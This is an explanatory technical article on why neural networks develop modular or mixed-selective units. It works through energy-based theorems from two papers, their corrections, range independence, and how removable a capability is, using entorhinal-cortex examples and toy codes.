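# When neural networks give each unit one variable and when they mix variables: source independence, range and removability

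## What are modular units and mixed-selective units?

A neural network, in a brain or in a computer, holds information in the activity of many units. A unit is one neuron, or one coordinate of a hidden layer (a layer between an artificial network's input and its output). The activity of a modular unit changes with only one feature of the world, while the activity of units that neuroscientists call mixed-selective depends on two or more features at once. Both kinds occur in brains and in artificial networks, sometimes in the same tissue or the same layer.

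Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that fire most strongly for an edge at one particular orientation. Findings like theirs encouraged the hope that a neuron could be understood by finding the concept it stands for. Using better recording methods, researchers have since found many neurons with no such concept. In machine learning, researchers on "disentangled" representations try to build networks in which each unit has one meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute, find some units with a clear meaning and many without one.

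Most of the theory of why a network becomes modular or mixed-selective comes from two papers. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied networks that have no negative activity and are penalized for both activity and connections. They asked which adequate code has the lowest total penalty when the features vary independently. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about any dataset, however its features are related.

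### Two cells from the entorhinal cortex

The medial entorhinal cortex, a region at the back edge of the rodent cortex, supplies much of the hippocampus's input and contains neurons that track where an animal is and how it moves. One well-known type, the head-direction cell, fires when the animal's head points in a particular direction, regardless of the animal's location, according to the review *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*. This makes it a standard example of a single-variable unit.

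A conjunctive grid cell is an example of a mixed-selective unit. An ordinary grid cell fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. A conjunctive grid cell has the same lattice, but *Grid cells are modulated by local head direction* reports that its firing fields appear only when the animal moves in a particular direction. The animal's position alone is therefore not enough to predict what the cell will do.

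Tukker, Beed and colleagues (2021), in *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex*, note that a large number of neurons in this region respond mainly to one variable, whereas individual neurons in most other higher brain areas show mixed selectivity. Many neurons in the region still carry more than one variable. Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, recorded 794 neurons from 14 mice foraging for scattered food. They fitted models that predicted each neuron's spikes from position, head direction, running speed and the phase of a background brain rhythm, and kept an extra variable only if it improved prediction on data not used for fitting. By this test, 292 of the neurons (37%) carried two or more of the three navigational variables. The older method, which scores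 how closely a neuron's response matches an expected shape, found 54 in the same recordings. The model-based test also classed as mixed 42% of the cells that the older method labels grid cells and 80% of those it labels head-direction cells.

So the textbook single-variable cell is usually a cell with one dominant variable and some sensitivity to others. Tukker and colleagues accept that most cells in the region may have some tuning to place, speed and direction, but argue that the weights are very unequal. That seems a fair reading of the data, so the all-or-nothing definitions below describe an ideal that real neurons approach to different degrees.

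### Sources, and two ways to code them

Suppose an animal runs along a track and receives a reward at each stop. From stop to stop, its position $p$ varies between −1 (the start of the track) and 1 (the far end), and the reward size $r$ varies between −1 (the smallest) and 1 (the largest). Both are sources, meaning underlying quantities that vary across the data. (Other terms for a source are "factor", "latent variable" and "task variable".) A source need not appear directly in the input. The animal sees walls and tastes juice, and its brain must infer position and reward size from them, much as an image model receives pixels rather than "colour" or "camera angle".

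Now give a network two units with which to hold the two sources. One option is

$$A = p + 1, \qquad B = r + 1.$$

Another is

$$C = 0.8p - 0.6r + 1.4, \qquad D = 0.6p + 0.8r + 1.4.$$

A unit's weights are the numbers that multiply $p$ and $r$. Whittington and colleagues use the weights 0.8 and −0.6 for a unit in their illustration, and $D$ is that unit's natural counterpart. $A$ depends only on position and $B$ only on reward, so they form a modular code, in which each unit depends on at most one source. $C$ and $D$ each depend on both sources, so they are mixed-selective units.

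The mixed code holds the same information as the modular code and differs only in how it spreads that information over the units. Subtracting 1.4 from each activity, then adding 0.8 times the result for $C$ to 0.6 times the result for $D$, cancels the reward terms and gives $p$ exactly. A similar sum gives $r$.

A modular code can use several units for the same source. Whittington and colleagues point out that a network could replace a unit with four copies, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight, without changing the output, the total squared activity or the total squared weight. Because the definition requires each unit to encode at most one source, it also allows silent units, and a completely silent network would satisfy it. The definition therefore also needs to require that the code lose no source. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026), a later treatment of the same kind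 of network, includes this requirement by specifying that each neuron's activity is a multiple of one source plus a constant, and that every source has at least one neuron.

A unit's activity can also correlate with a variable it does not depend on. If large rewards usually come at the far end of the track, the activity of $A$ will correlate with reward. $A$ is still modular, because changing the reward at a fixed position does not change its activity. An experimenter who only plots firing against reward would wrongly conclude that $A$ depends on reward.

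$C$ and $D$ are linear mixtures, meaning weighted sums of sources. A conjunctive grid cell is a nonlinear mixture, because direction acts more like a gate on the cell's response to place. The standard explanation for why brains have nonlinear mixtures is that they can make some computations easier for downstream cells.

### Nonnegativity and the two energies

The theory adds constraints that favor some codes over others. These constraints come from biology, but most have familiar counterparts in machine learning.

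A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its summed input when that sum is above zero and outputs zero otherwise, so its output is never negative. Dorrell and colleagues treat the ReLU as the machine-learning analogue of the nonnegativity of neurons' firing rates.

The bias is the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. In $A$ a bias of 1 lifts the lowest value of $p$ to zero. $C$ needs a bias of 1.4, because its weighted sum falls to −1.4 when the animal is at the start of the track and receives the largest reward. If that combination never occurred, a smaller bias would be enough.

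Activity energy is the sum of the units' squared activities, averaged over the data. In a brain it represents the metabolic energy that neurons use to fire, and in an artificial network it is a penalty that the designer adds to the training objective. If $p$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the activity energy of $A$ is 4/3, with 1/3 from the variation in position and 1 from the square of the bias.

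Weight energy is the sum of the squared connection weights. Weight decay, the usual training penalty, acts on the same quantity. Without a penalty on weight energy, a network could divide every activity by ten and multiply every outgoing weight by ten, which would cut its activity energy a hundredfold without changing its output. In the running example, the modular and mixed codes have the same weight energy, 2 for the incoming weights and 2 for the outgoing ones, so any difference in their total energy must come from activity.

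Put together, Dorrell and colleagues' version of the problem is to choose weights and biases that minimise

$$\big\langle \lVert z \rVert^2 \big\rangle + \lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{out}} \rVert^2\right),$$

where $z$ is the list of unit activities, the angle brackets average over the data, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the incoming and outgoing weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much weights cost relative to activity. Every activity must stay at or above zero, and a linear readout (a weighted sum of the activities plus a constant) must recover every source exactly. Whether the winner looks like $A$ and $B$ or like $C$ and $D$ depends on how the sources occur together.

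### Four ways for two sources to occur together

The support of a dataset is the set of combinations of source values that occur in it, however rarely. A corner is a combination in which each source takes its highest or lowest value. For position and reward, the four corners pair the smallest or largest reward with the start or the far end. Range independence means that every corner is in the support.

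If the experimenter sets the reward by a dice roll, regardless of the animal's position, the sources are independent, and knowing the position doesn't help in guessing the reward. If the reward is nearly always high at the far end and nearly always low at the start, with an occasional exception each way, position and reward are strongly correlated, but all four corners (the combinations of start or far end with low or high reward) still occur. If the reward can be high or low at the far end but is never high at the start, one corner is missing. If the reward follows from the position, the sources determine each other and the data lie along a line or curve when plotted, so there is arguably only one source.

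The table gives example frequencies for each arrangement, using only the extreme values. The last column is the multi-information, which measures how far the joint frequencies depart from what independent sources would give. It is zero when the sources are independent and at most one bit for two sources with two values each.

| Arrangement | Start, small reward | Start, large reward | Far end, small reward | Far end, large reward | Multi-information (bits) |
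|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Correlated, all corners present | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% | 0.86 |
| Correlated, one corner missing | 33% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 0.25 |
| Fully determined | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

The correlated arrangement with all its corners is much further from independence than the one missing a corner. How strongly two sources depend on each other and whether some extreme combination never occurs are separate properties of a dataset, and a theory of modular codes has to specify which one matters.

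Both papers simulate less artificial cases. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to report an agent's own position and its displacement from a reward. When rewards landed at random in every room, the two variables were independent. When some rooms had random rewards and the others used one of two fixed spots, the variables became correlated, but every combination was still possible. When all the rooms used the fixed spots, some combinations disappeared. Whittington and colleagues modelled a task in which objects always stay in the same places, so an animal's location predicts where the objects are. This is close to the fully determined arrangement.

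In this theory, "occurs" means occurs in the data that the network actually receives, and a finite sample can miss a rare corner by chance. A combination with a probability of 1% is missing from about 37% of samples of 100 stops.

### Why removal depends on the code

Removability is the degree to which one capability can be removed without harming the rest, and it depends on the code. Suppose a developer wants the trained network in the running example to lose reward and keep position. With the modular code, the developer can fix $B$ at zero, and the readout of position stays exact because it uses only $A$. With the mixed code, no unit carries only reward. If position and reward are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then after $C$ is deleted, the best linear readout from $D$ still recovers 64% of the variance in reward but only 36% of the variance in position. Deleting $D$ instead reverses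 these figures. Either deletion damages the readout of position and leaves some information about reward.

Even in this two-unit toy example, mixing does not rule out removal. A developer who knew the weights of $C$ and $D$ could subtract the reward component from both units and leave position intact. But with mixed units, the developer has to find the right direction across many units instead of the right units, which is harder when nobody has labelled the sources. A modular code does not guarantee removal either. If reward follows from position, anyone who retrains the readout can compute reward from $A$ alone after $B$ is deleted, and no deletion that spares position will prevent this.

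## Why do nonnegative activity and an energy cost push each unit towards one variable?

In the running example, activity energy is the only part of the cost function that can differ between the modular code ($A$ and $B$) and the mixed code ($C$ and $D$). If position and reward are independent, the modular code uses much less energy, and the whole difference comes from the biases.

A unit's mean squared activity is the variance of its activity plus the square of its average activity. Let $p$ and $r$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1/3. The variance of $C$ is $0.8^2/3 + 0.6^2/3 = 1/3$, the same as the variance of $A$. Because the sources average zero, each unit's average activity is just its bias. The biases are 1 for $A$ and $B$ and 1.4 for $C$. $D$ needs 1.4 too, for the stops where position and reward are both at their lowest. The two totals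 are

$$2\left(\tfrac13 + 1^2\right) \approx 2.67 \quad\text{(modular)}, \qquad 2\left(\tfrac13 + 1.4^2\right) \approx 4.59 \quad\text{(mixed)}.$$

If each stop is plotted as a point whose coordinates are the activities of the two units, the points fill a square, and changing from one of these codes to the other rotates the square. Nonnegativity requires the whole square to lie in the upper right quadrant. An upright square can lie against both axes, with its centre at (1, 1). A tilted square touches the axes only at its corners, so its centre has to be further out, at (1.4, 1.4) for $C$ and $D$. The activity energy is the mean squared distance of the points from the origin, so the tilted square has higher energy. If activity could be negative, both squares would be centred on the origin and have the same energy, 0.67, so minimising energy would not favour either code.

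The table gives the energy for several tilts $\theta$. The two units have weights of size $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$.

| Tilt of the code | Sum of variances | Sum of squared biases | Activity energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° ($A$ and $B$) | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 5° | 0.67 | 2.35 | 3.01 |
| About 37° ($C$ and $D$) | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| 45° (equal mixing) | 0.67 | 4.00 | 4.67 |

For tilts up to 90° the energy is $8/3 + 2\sin 2\theta$. Near zero, the increase is proportional to the tilt, not to its square, so even slight mixing adds noticeable energy, with a tilt of 5° adding 13%. The extra energy from mixing also rises with the number of sources. With four sources, a code of four units that each weight every source by plus or minus one half needs biases of 2 and has an energy of about 17.3, against 5.3 for the modular code.

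Whittington and colleagues point out that the bias can naturally be interpreted as a neuron's baseline firing rate. Firing above the baseline then represents one sign of the source, and firing below it represents the other.

### The general argument, when the units receive the sources directly

Theorem 1 of Whittington and colleagues extends this calculation to any number of sources and units. Let $e$ be a list of $k$ independent sources, each with mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$, lowest value $-a$ and highest value $a$. The activities of the units are

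$$z = Me + b,$$

where $M_{jk}$ is the weight of source $k$ in unit $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$. Each row of $M$ belongs to one unit, so a code is modular when every row has at most one nonzero entry. The theorem imposes two constraints. No activity may be negative, and the variances of the units must add up to a fixed number $C$ greater than zero, which rules out a silent network. (This $C$ is a total variance and has nothing to do with the unit $C$ above.) Under these constraints, every code with the lowest activity energy is modular.

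The proof starts by splitting the energy, as in the example:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(z_j) + \sum_j b_j^2 .$$

Next comes the size of each bias. A source with a positive weight pulls the unit down furthest when it equals $-a$, and a source with a negative weight does so when it equals $a$. Because the sources are independent, all of these worst cases sometimes coincide, and the bias has to cover their sum:

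$$b_j \ge a\sum_k |M_{jk}| .$$

A larger bias would add energy without adding information, so the cheapest code takes the smallest bias allowed. Squaring it gives

$$b_j^2 = a^2\sum_k M_{jk}^2 + a^2\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}| .$$

The variance of unit $j$ is $\sigma^2\sum_k M_{jk}^2$, so the first part of the squared bias is simply that variance multiplied by $a^2/\sigma^2$. Adding up over all units, and using the fact that the variances sum to $C$, gives

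$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \left(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C \;+\; a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}| .$$

The first term is the same for every code. The second, the cross term, is never negative and is zero only when no unit has two nonzero weights. In the running example, the cross term of the mixed code is $2 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 1.92$, the gap between 4.59 and 2.67. Because the cross term contains absolute values, giving a unit's two weights opposite signs does not reduce it.

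The proof uses independence to make the variance of a weighted sum equal the sum of its terms' variances, though uncorrelated sources would be enough for this. Independence also guarantees that the sources' worst cases coincide, but for that it is enough that the extreme combinations of source values occur.

Theorem 1 does not fully explain useful codes. One of its lowest-energy codes has a single active unit that represents one source and omits the others, since that code has the required variance and no cross term. The variance constraint prevents the network from being inactive but does not make it represent every source.

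### When the units receive only mixtures

Theorem 2 closes this gap, and it also covers the more realistic case in which the network never receives the sources themselves. Its data are $x = De$, where each column of the matrix $D$ describes how one source shows up in the observations. The units must predict the observations exactly through a linear readout, $x = Wz + b_x$. In its corrected form the theorem makes these assumptions:

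- the activities are a linear function of the sources plus a bias, $z = Me + b$;
- no activity is negative;
- the readout weights have a fixed total squared size, $\lVert W\rVert^2 = K$;
- the columns of $D$ are orthonormal up to a common scale, meaning perpendicular to one another and equally long.

Then every code with the lowest activity energy is modular, and every source has at least one unit.

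Exact prediction requires $WM = D$. Since the columns of $D$ are perpendicular, no source can be missing from $M$, because $W$ could not bring it back. The next step concerns the price of a small code. If the units vary little with the sources, the readout weights must be large to restore the observations to full size. When all columns of $D$ have length $d$, this trade-off takes the form

$$\lVert M\rVert^2 \ge \frac{k^2 d^2}{K},$$

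with equality only if the columns of $M$ are also perpendicular and equally long and the readout wastes no weight on directions that carry no source. Since the sum of the variances is $\sigma^2\lVert M\rVert^2$, the energy formula from Theorem 1 becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 \ge (\sigma^2+a^2)\frac{k^2d^2}{K} + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}| .$$

A modular code with equally long columns reaches the lower bound on the first term and makes the second term zero, so no code can have lower energy. For the running example, with $k = 2$, $d = 1$ and $K = 2$, the bound is $8/3$, which is the energy of $A$ and $B$.

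Dorrell and colleagues separate the roles of the two energies in a similar way. They prove that, if the strength of each source's code is held fixed, weight energy is lowest whenever the codes for different sources are perpendicular. Both the modular code and the code made of $C$ and $D$ have this property. Minimizing weight energy therefore narrows the choice to perpendicular codes, and minimizing activity energy then selects the modular ones.

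Without a cap on $W$, no code would have the lowest energy, because the network could always shrink its activity further and enlarge its readout weights to compensate. A trained network has a penalty on its weights instead of a cap, but its best code is still modular, because the best code is modular for every value of $K$, including the one the penalty leads to. Whittington and colleagues show that with a penalty on the readout weights, the activity and weight penalties are equal at the optimum.

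The linearity assumption excludes units that respond nonlinearly. The published version of the theorem omitted this assumption, and a later correction gives a nonlinear code that mixes sources and uses less energy than any linear one. The theorem also assumes, for mathematical convenience, that all sources have the same variance and range.

The most delicate assumption is that $D$ has orthonormal columns, which makes the weight cost the same for every rotation of the code. If two columns point in similar directions, the two sources affect the data similarly, and the readout needs less weight if the units represent them with similar activity, which favours mixing. Whittington and colleagues prove that the assumption holds approximately for a random $D$ with many observations and few sources. The cosine of the angle between two columns of such a matrix is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$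 observations, or 0.1 for 100 observations. They conjecture, but have not proved, that modular codes are optimal for any $D$ if the weight penalty is small enough.

*Convex Efficient Coding* settles this with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for arbitrary linear mixing. For two independent sources uniform between −1 and 1, with mixing columns of length 1 whose cosine has size $c$, the condition works out to

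$$\frac{4c}{3} + \frac{2\lambda c}{1-c^2} < 1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of incoming and outgoing weights relative to activity. With $\lambda = 1$ the modular code is optimal only up to a cosine of about 0.29. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is about 0.61, and as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero it rises to 0.75 and no further. The conjecture therefore fails for strongly aligned columns. A smaller weight penalty does not make the weight cost negligible, because the network responds with lower activity and larger readout weights until the two costs balance again. Still, a limit of 0.75 leaves plenty of room, and moderate overlap between the sources in the data does not by itself produce mixing when the weight penalty is light.

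### Why several units may share a source

Neither theorem limits the number of units per source. In a modular code, the energy due to source $k$ is $(\sigma^2 + a^2)\sum_j M_{jk}^2$, so splitting a source among more units doesn't change the energy if the sum of its squared weights stays the same. For example, four copies of a unit at half strength use the same energy as the original.

The mixed code illustrates the same point if we replace $C$ by two units, $0.8p + 0.8$ and $-0.6r + 0.6$, and $D$ by $0.6p + 0.6$ and $0.8r + 0.8$. The variance stays the same, but for each original unit the squared bias falls from 1.96 to a total of $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$ across its two replacements. The resulting modular code has two units for position and two for reward, and its activity energy is 2.67, the same as for $A$ and $B$. One of its reward units fires most for small rewards and the other for large ones.

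Some sources need several units in any case. For example, an animal's location on a floor has two dimensions, so a linear code needs at least two units to represent it. In practice, training may favour small groups of units, and Whittington and colleagues suggest this is because the network has fewer weights to align when each source uses fewer units.

### Removing the constraints one at a time

The theorems describe the code that uses the least energy, but a trained network has to find that code by gradient descent, with approximate predictions and with penalties in place of strict constraints. Whittington and colleagues tested whether networks with one hidden layer of 188 units find it. The data came from six independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1. The input was a random rotation of the sources, and the target was six weighted sums of them with random coefficients, so no single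 input or output was a source. The researchers generated 200,000 data points and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, drawing new mixing matrices each time.

The loss combined the squared prediction error with penalties on activity and on weights. They imposed nonnegativity either with a ReLU or with a penalty on negative activity. They scored each network using mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about a source from a unit's activity. For each active unit, they divided its highest mutual information with any one source by its total over all six. They then averaged these shares and rescaled the result, so that a score of 1 means every unit carries information about only one source and 0 means every unit carries equal information about all six. The score does not drop when several units encode the same source.

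Networks with nonnegative activity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty split into separate groups of units, one for each source. Networks missing any one of these constraints, or all three, mixed the sources. The theory explains why removing any one constraint leads to mixing. Without nonnegativity, units do not need biases, so all rotations of a code incur the same penalty. Without the activity penalty, biases incur no penalty. Without the weight penalty, activity can shrink until the activity penalty has little effect.

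The experiment is small and uses ideal sources, which are perfectly independent and have identical ranges. But it covers a case that Theorem 2 does not, because the targets came from a random six-by-six matrix whose columns are far from perpendicular. The cosine between two columns is typically about 0.4, yet the sources still separated. This fits with the tolerance for moderate overlap, although each matrix has 15 pairs of columns, and some pairs will have overlapped a good deal more.

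### Why a sparsity penalty is not a substitute

A ReLU makes activity sparse (often zero) as well as nonnegative, so Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparsity, rather than nonnegativity, causes the separation. They ran the same experiment with a sparsity penalty, which depends on the absolute size of each activity instead of its square. The sources stayed mixed at every penalty strength they tried. Sparsity penalties on the weights did not separate them either.

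When activity can take either sign, a sparsity penalty can favour mixing. The penalty is the same at every point on a diamond around the origin, and a square of data fits best inside a diamond when it is turned by 45°. With two sources uniform between −1 and 1, the average absolute activity, summed over both units, is 1 for the modular code and about 0.94 for the code that mixes the sources equally, so the penalty is lowest for the most mixed code.

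The average absolute activity of a nonnegative unit is its bias, so a sparsity penalty on nonnegative units adds up their biases. Dorrell and colleagues extended their analysis to penalties that raise each activity to some power. For independent sources, they prove that the modular code has a strictly lower penalty for any power above 1, but only that it is no worse at a power of exactly 1, which is the sparsity penalty. Splitting $C$ into its two single-source units, for instance, replaces a bias of 1.4 with biases of 0.8 and 0.6, which leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged. The same split lowers a squared penalty, since $1.4^2$ is larger than $0.8^2 + 0.6^2$. The sparsity penalty still favours the modular code in this example, because it favours codes that concentrate each source in one unit, and $A$ and $B$ have a total bias of 2 against 2.8 for $C$ and $D$.

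Sparsity does separate categories, where exactly one of several alternatives is present at a time. Suppose each category evokes its own pattern of nonnegative activity and the readout is a weighted sum with no added constant (bias). Whittington and colleagues prove that, for a fixed readout norm and equally likely, equally distinguishable categories, the patterns that use the least energy are perpendicular. Two nonnegative patterns can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so each unit responds to at most one category. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce examples from six categories, each category got its own units under either the full set of constraints or a sparsity penalty.

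## Must the variables be independent, or is it enough that every extreme combination occurs?

The most energy-efficient code can be modular even when the sources are not independent. Dorrell and colleagues found that whether a dataset leads to a modular code depends mostly on the outer edge of the data. If every combination of extreme source values occurs, the most energy-efficient code is modular however strongly the sources are correlated. Some datasets with none of these combinations still give modular codes, provided the missing regions are small.

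As in the running example, the problem is to find, among nonnegative codes with an exact linear readout, the one that minimizes activity energy plus $\lambda$ times weight energy. The network receives the sources directly and has more units than sources. The data are a finite list of points $s^{[i]}$, and the theory assumes nothing about how the sources are related.

### A dataset with one corner missing

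Suppose there are two sources and three equally likely data points, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The frequencies are the same as in the earlier arrangement with one missing corner, relabelled so that the missing corner is $(-1,-1)$.

A unit that computes $s_1 + s_2$ has activity 2, 0 and 0 at the three points. It needs no bias, because the only combination that would make its activity negative never occurs. Its activity energy is $4/3$.

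Now replace it with two single-source units whose weights have the same size. The cheapest choices are $1 - s_1$ and $1 - s_2$, each of which is active at only one of the three points. Each has an energy of $4/3$, so together they cost $8/3$, twice as much as the mixed unit. (The signs matter here. The unit $1 + s_1$ is active at two points and costs $8/3$ by itself.)

The code needs more than the mixed unit, because the two sources can't be recovered from $s_1 + s_2$ alone. Adding the unit $s_1 - s_2 + 2$ makes both recoverable, but its penalty is large. The pair has a total penalty of 8, compared with $16/3$ for a modular code with the same total squared weight. The best code for these data therefore keeps both single-source units and moves some of their weight to the unit $s_1 + s_2$.

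### The inequality

Theorem 2.1 makes the same comparison for every possible mixed unit. Let $\bar s_j$ be source $j$ minus its mean. If a source's lowest value lies further from its mean than its highest value does, reverse the sign of that source. This is only a relabelling, and it means that a single-source unit with a positive weight always has the cheaper orientation. The optimal code is then modular if and only if

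$$\Big(\min_i\, w\cdot\bar s^{[i]}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar s_j \bar s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j w_j^2\Big(\min_i \bar s_j^{[i]}\Big)^2$$

for every list of weights $w$ that mixes at least two sources.

The squared minimum on the left is the squared bias of a unit with weights $w$. The sum over pairs is the variance the unit gains or loses through correlations between its sources. The right side contains the squared biases of the single-source units that could replace it. Each source alone contributes the same variance to the mixed unit as to its replacement, so these terms cancel. The left side minus the right side is the activity energy the network saves by splitting the unit.

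In the three-point example, the relabelling reverses both sources, so the unit $s_1 + s_2$ has weights $(-1,-1)$. Its squared bias is $4/9$ and its correlation term is $-8/9$, while the replacements have squared biases totalling $8/9$. The left side falls short by $4/3$, which is the difference between the energies $4/3$ and $8/3$. One such violation makes the optimal code mix, at least in part.

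The inequality depends on how far the data extend in each direction and on the covariance of each pair of sources. A point in the middle of the data has only a small effect, through the means and covariances. The published theorem requires the strict inequality for every $w$, but the two sides are equal by construction when $w$ has a single nonzero weight. *Convex Efficient Coding* states the condition more carefully and allows equality along the source axes.

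### All four corners, with any correlation

Now suppose that all four corners of the square occur. Let $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ each have probability $(1+\rho)/4$, and let the other two corners each have probability $(1-\rho)/4$. The two sources each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$.

When $\rho$ is positive, mixing does best with weights $(1,-1)$, because the difference between two positively correlated sources varies little. The lowest value of $s_1 - s_2$ is $-2$, so the inequality reads

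$$4 - 2\rho > 2 ,$$

which holds for every $\rho$ below 1. For weights $(1,1)$ it reads $4 + 2\rho > 2$, which holds for every $\rho$ above $-1$. Other weights give the same result, and the modular code is optimal unless the two sources determine each other completely.

The advantage of separate units does shrink as the correlation $\rho$ between the sources grows, though. The unit $s_1 - s_2 + 2$ has a mean squared activity of $6 - 2\rho$, while its two replacements have a total of 4. The mixed unit's value is therefore 50% higher for independent sources, but only 2% higher at $\rho = 0.96$, the correlation in the earlier arrangement with frequencies of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%.

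### The ellipse test

Checking infinitely many lists of weights is impractical, so Theorem 2.2 turns the inequality into a picture. Collect the data's properties in a matrix $F$. Its diagonal entries are the squared distances from each source's mean to its nearer extreme, $(\min_i \bar s_j^{[i]})^2$, and its other entries are the covariances with their signs reversed, $-\langle \bar s_j \bar s_k\rangle$. The inequality becomes

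$$\Big(\min_i\, w\cdot\bar s^{[i]}\Big)^2 > w^{\mathsf T} F w .$$

For each direction $w$, the equation $w\cdot x = \sqrt{w^{\mathsf T}Fw}$ describes a straight line. If all the data lie on the same side of the line as the mean, the inequality fails and the code mixes. Together these lines wrap around the ellipse

$$E = \{\,y : y^{\mathsf T}F^{-1}y = 1\,\} .$$

The optimal code is therefore modular if and only if the convex hull of the data encloses $E$. (For two sources, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.)

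For uncorrelated sources with mean 0 and range −1 to 1, $E$ is the circle of radius 1. Suppose the data fill the square evenly except for a triangle cut from each of the four corners. The circle still fits inside the remaining region, and the optimal code remains modular, as long as the short sides of each triangle are below about 0.59. Cuts of about that size remove 17% of the square, including every corner. With larger cuts, the optimal code mixes the sources.

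Correlation stretches the ellipse towards the rare corners. In the four-corner example, these corners lie $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ from the centre, and $E$ reaches a distance of $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ in their direction. That distance is 1 with no correlation and 1.40 at $\rho = 0.96$. So correlation does not cause mixing here, but the stronger it is, the less of a rare corner can be missing before the units mix.

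For the three-point dataset, $F$ has no inverse, and the ellipse collapses into a line segment from $(1,1)$ to $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$. The three points form a triangle whose long side lies on $s_1 + s_2 = 0$, so the segment's lower end is outside the triangle.

The ellipse test can wrongly indicate that a code must mix, an error the inequality avoids. Dorrell and colleagues state that if $F$ has both positive and negative eigenvalues, $E$ is unbounded and the code must mix, but this is not true in general. For example, two sources might each equal 1 on 10% of occasions and 0 otherwise, with both equal to 1 on 5% of occasions. The diagonal entries of $F$ are then 0.01 and the others are −0.04, so its eigenvalues are 0.05 and −0.03. Yet all four corners occur, and the inequality holds for every mixture. The unit $s_1 + s_2$, for instance, has a mean squared activity of 0.3, against a total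 of 0.2 for separate units. The inequality holds automatically in directions where $w^{\mathsf T}Fw$ is negative, so an unbounded $E$ does not imply a violation. For rare events that tend to happen together, the inequality is the safer test.

### Why it is enough for every corner to occur

Corollary 2.3 covers range-independent sources, and its proof is short. Take a unit that mixes two sources with any weights. If all four corners occur, the two sources' worst cases coincide, as they do for independent sources, and the bias has to cover both in full. The unit's activity is then $a + b$, where $a$ depends only on the first source, $b$ depends only on the second, and neither is ever negative. Its energy is

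$$\langle (a+b)^2\rangle = \langle a^2\rangle + \langle b^2\rangle + 2\langle ab\rangle .$$

The product $ab$ is never negative, and it is positive at the opposite corner, which also occurs. Its average $\langle ab\rangle$ is therefore positive, although correlation can make it small, so two units with activities $a$ and $b$ use less energy than the mixed unit. The weights in a mixed unit can have any combination of signs, and each combination puts the worst case in a different corner, so the argument uses all four corners.

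The corollary's printed condition is too weak. It requires only that the other source reach its lowest value at one of the points where the first source is at either extreme. The three-point dataset satisfies this condition, but its optimal code mixes the sources. The proof needs the data to include all the corners, which is the condition Dorrell and colleagues give in the accompanying text.

The corollary's condition also covers only pairs of sources, which is not enough when there are three or more. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent coin flips with values 1 and −1, and let $s_3 = s_1 s_2$. Any two of the three sources are independent, so every pair has all four of its corners, but the data contain only four of the eight joint corners. The unit $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + 1$ has activity 4 at one of the four data points and 0 at the other three. Its mean squared activity is 4, less than the total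 of 6 for its three single-source replacements.

Range independence, properly stated, is thus hard to satisfy when there are many sources. Twenty two-valued sources have more than a million extreme combinations, and few datasets include them all. The inequality is a much weaker condition. If the sources are uncorrelated and take the values 1 and −1 equally often, it requires only that every mixture of them fall more than one standard deviation below its mean for at least one data point. A random sample should normally meet that requirement if it has many times more points than sources. The mixture in the coin-flip example fails because its standard deviation is 1.73 and it never falls below −1.

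### Why the strength of the weight penalty drops out

$\lambda$ does not appear in the inequality or in the equation of the ellipse. This is surprising, because a heavier weight penalty makes small weights matter more relative to the rest of the loss.

A modular code is perpendicular, so it already has the lowest weight energy for a given strength of each source's code. If splitting every mixed unit also lowers activity energy, a modular code minimises both energies, whatever their relative importance.

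If some mixture violates the inequality, mixing can lower the activity energy while raising the readout weight energy, and for small amounts of mixing the reduction is larger. Suppose we start from the modular code for the three-point dataset and move a share $q$ of each source's squared weight to the unit $s_1 + s_2$. The activity energy falls in proportion to $q$, while the readout weight energy rises only in proportion to $q^2$, because the modular code minimizes it. Moving 1% of the squared weight cuts activity energy by 0.5% and raises readout weight energy by 0.01%. A small enough $q$ therefore lowers the total, however large $\lambda$ is.

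The value of $\lambda$ does determine how much the best code mixes. For the three-point dataset, the optimal share works out to

$$q = A - \sqrt{A^2 - 1}, \qquad A = 2 + \tfrac32\lambda .$$

The mixed unit takes about 27% of each source's squared weight when $\lambda$ is close to zero, 15% when $\lambda = 1$ and 3% when $\lambda = 10$. A network with a heavy weight penalty could therefore look modular to an experimenter even though its optimal code is mixed. The two costs also separate only when the network receives the sources directly. When the inputs overlap, the condition depends on $\lambda$ again.

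### Tests in linear networks

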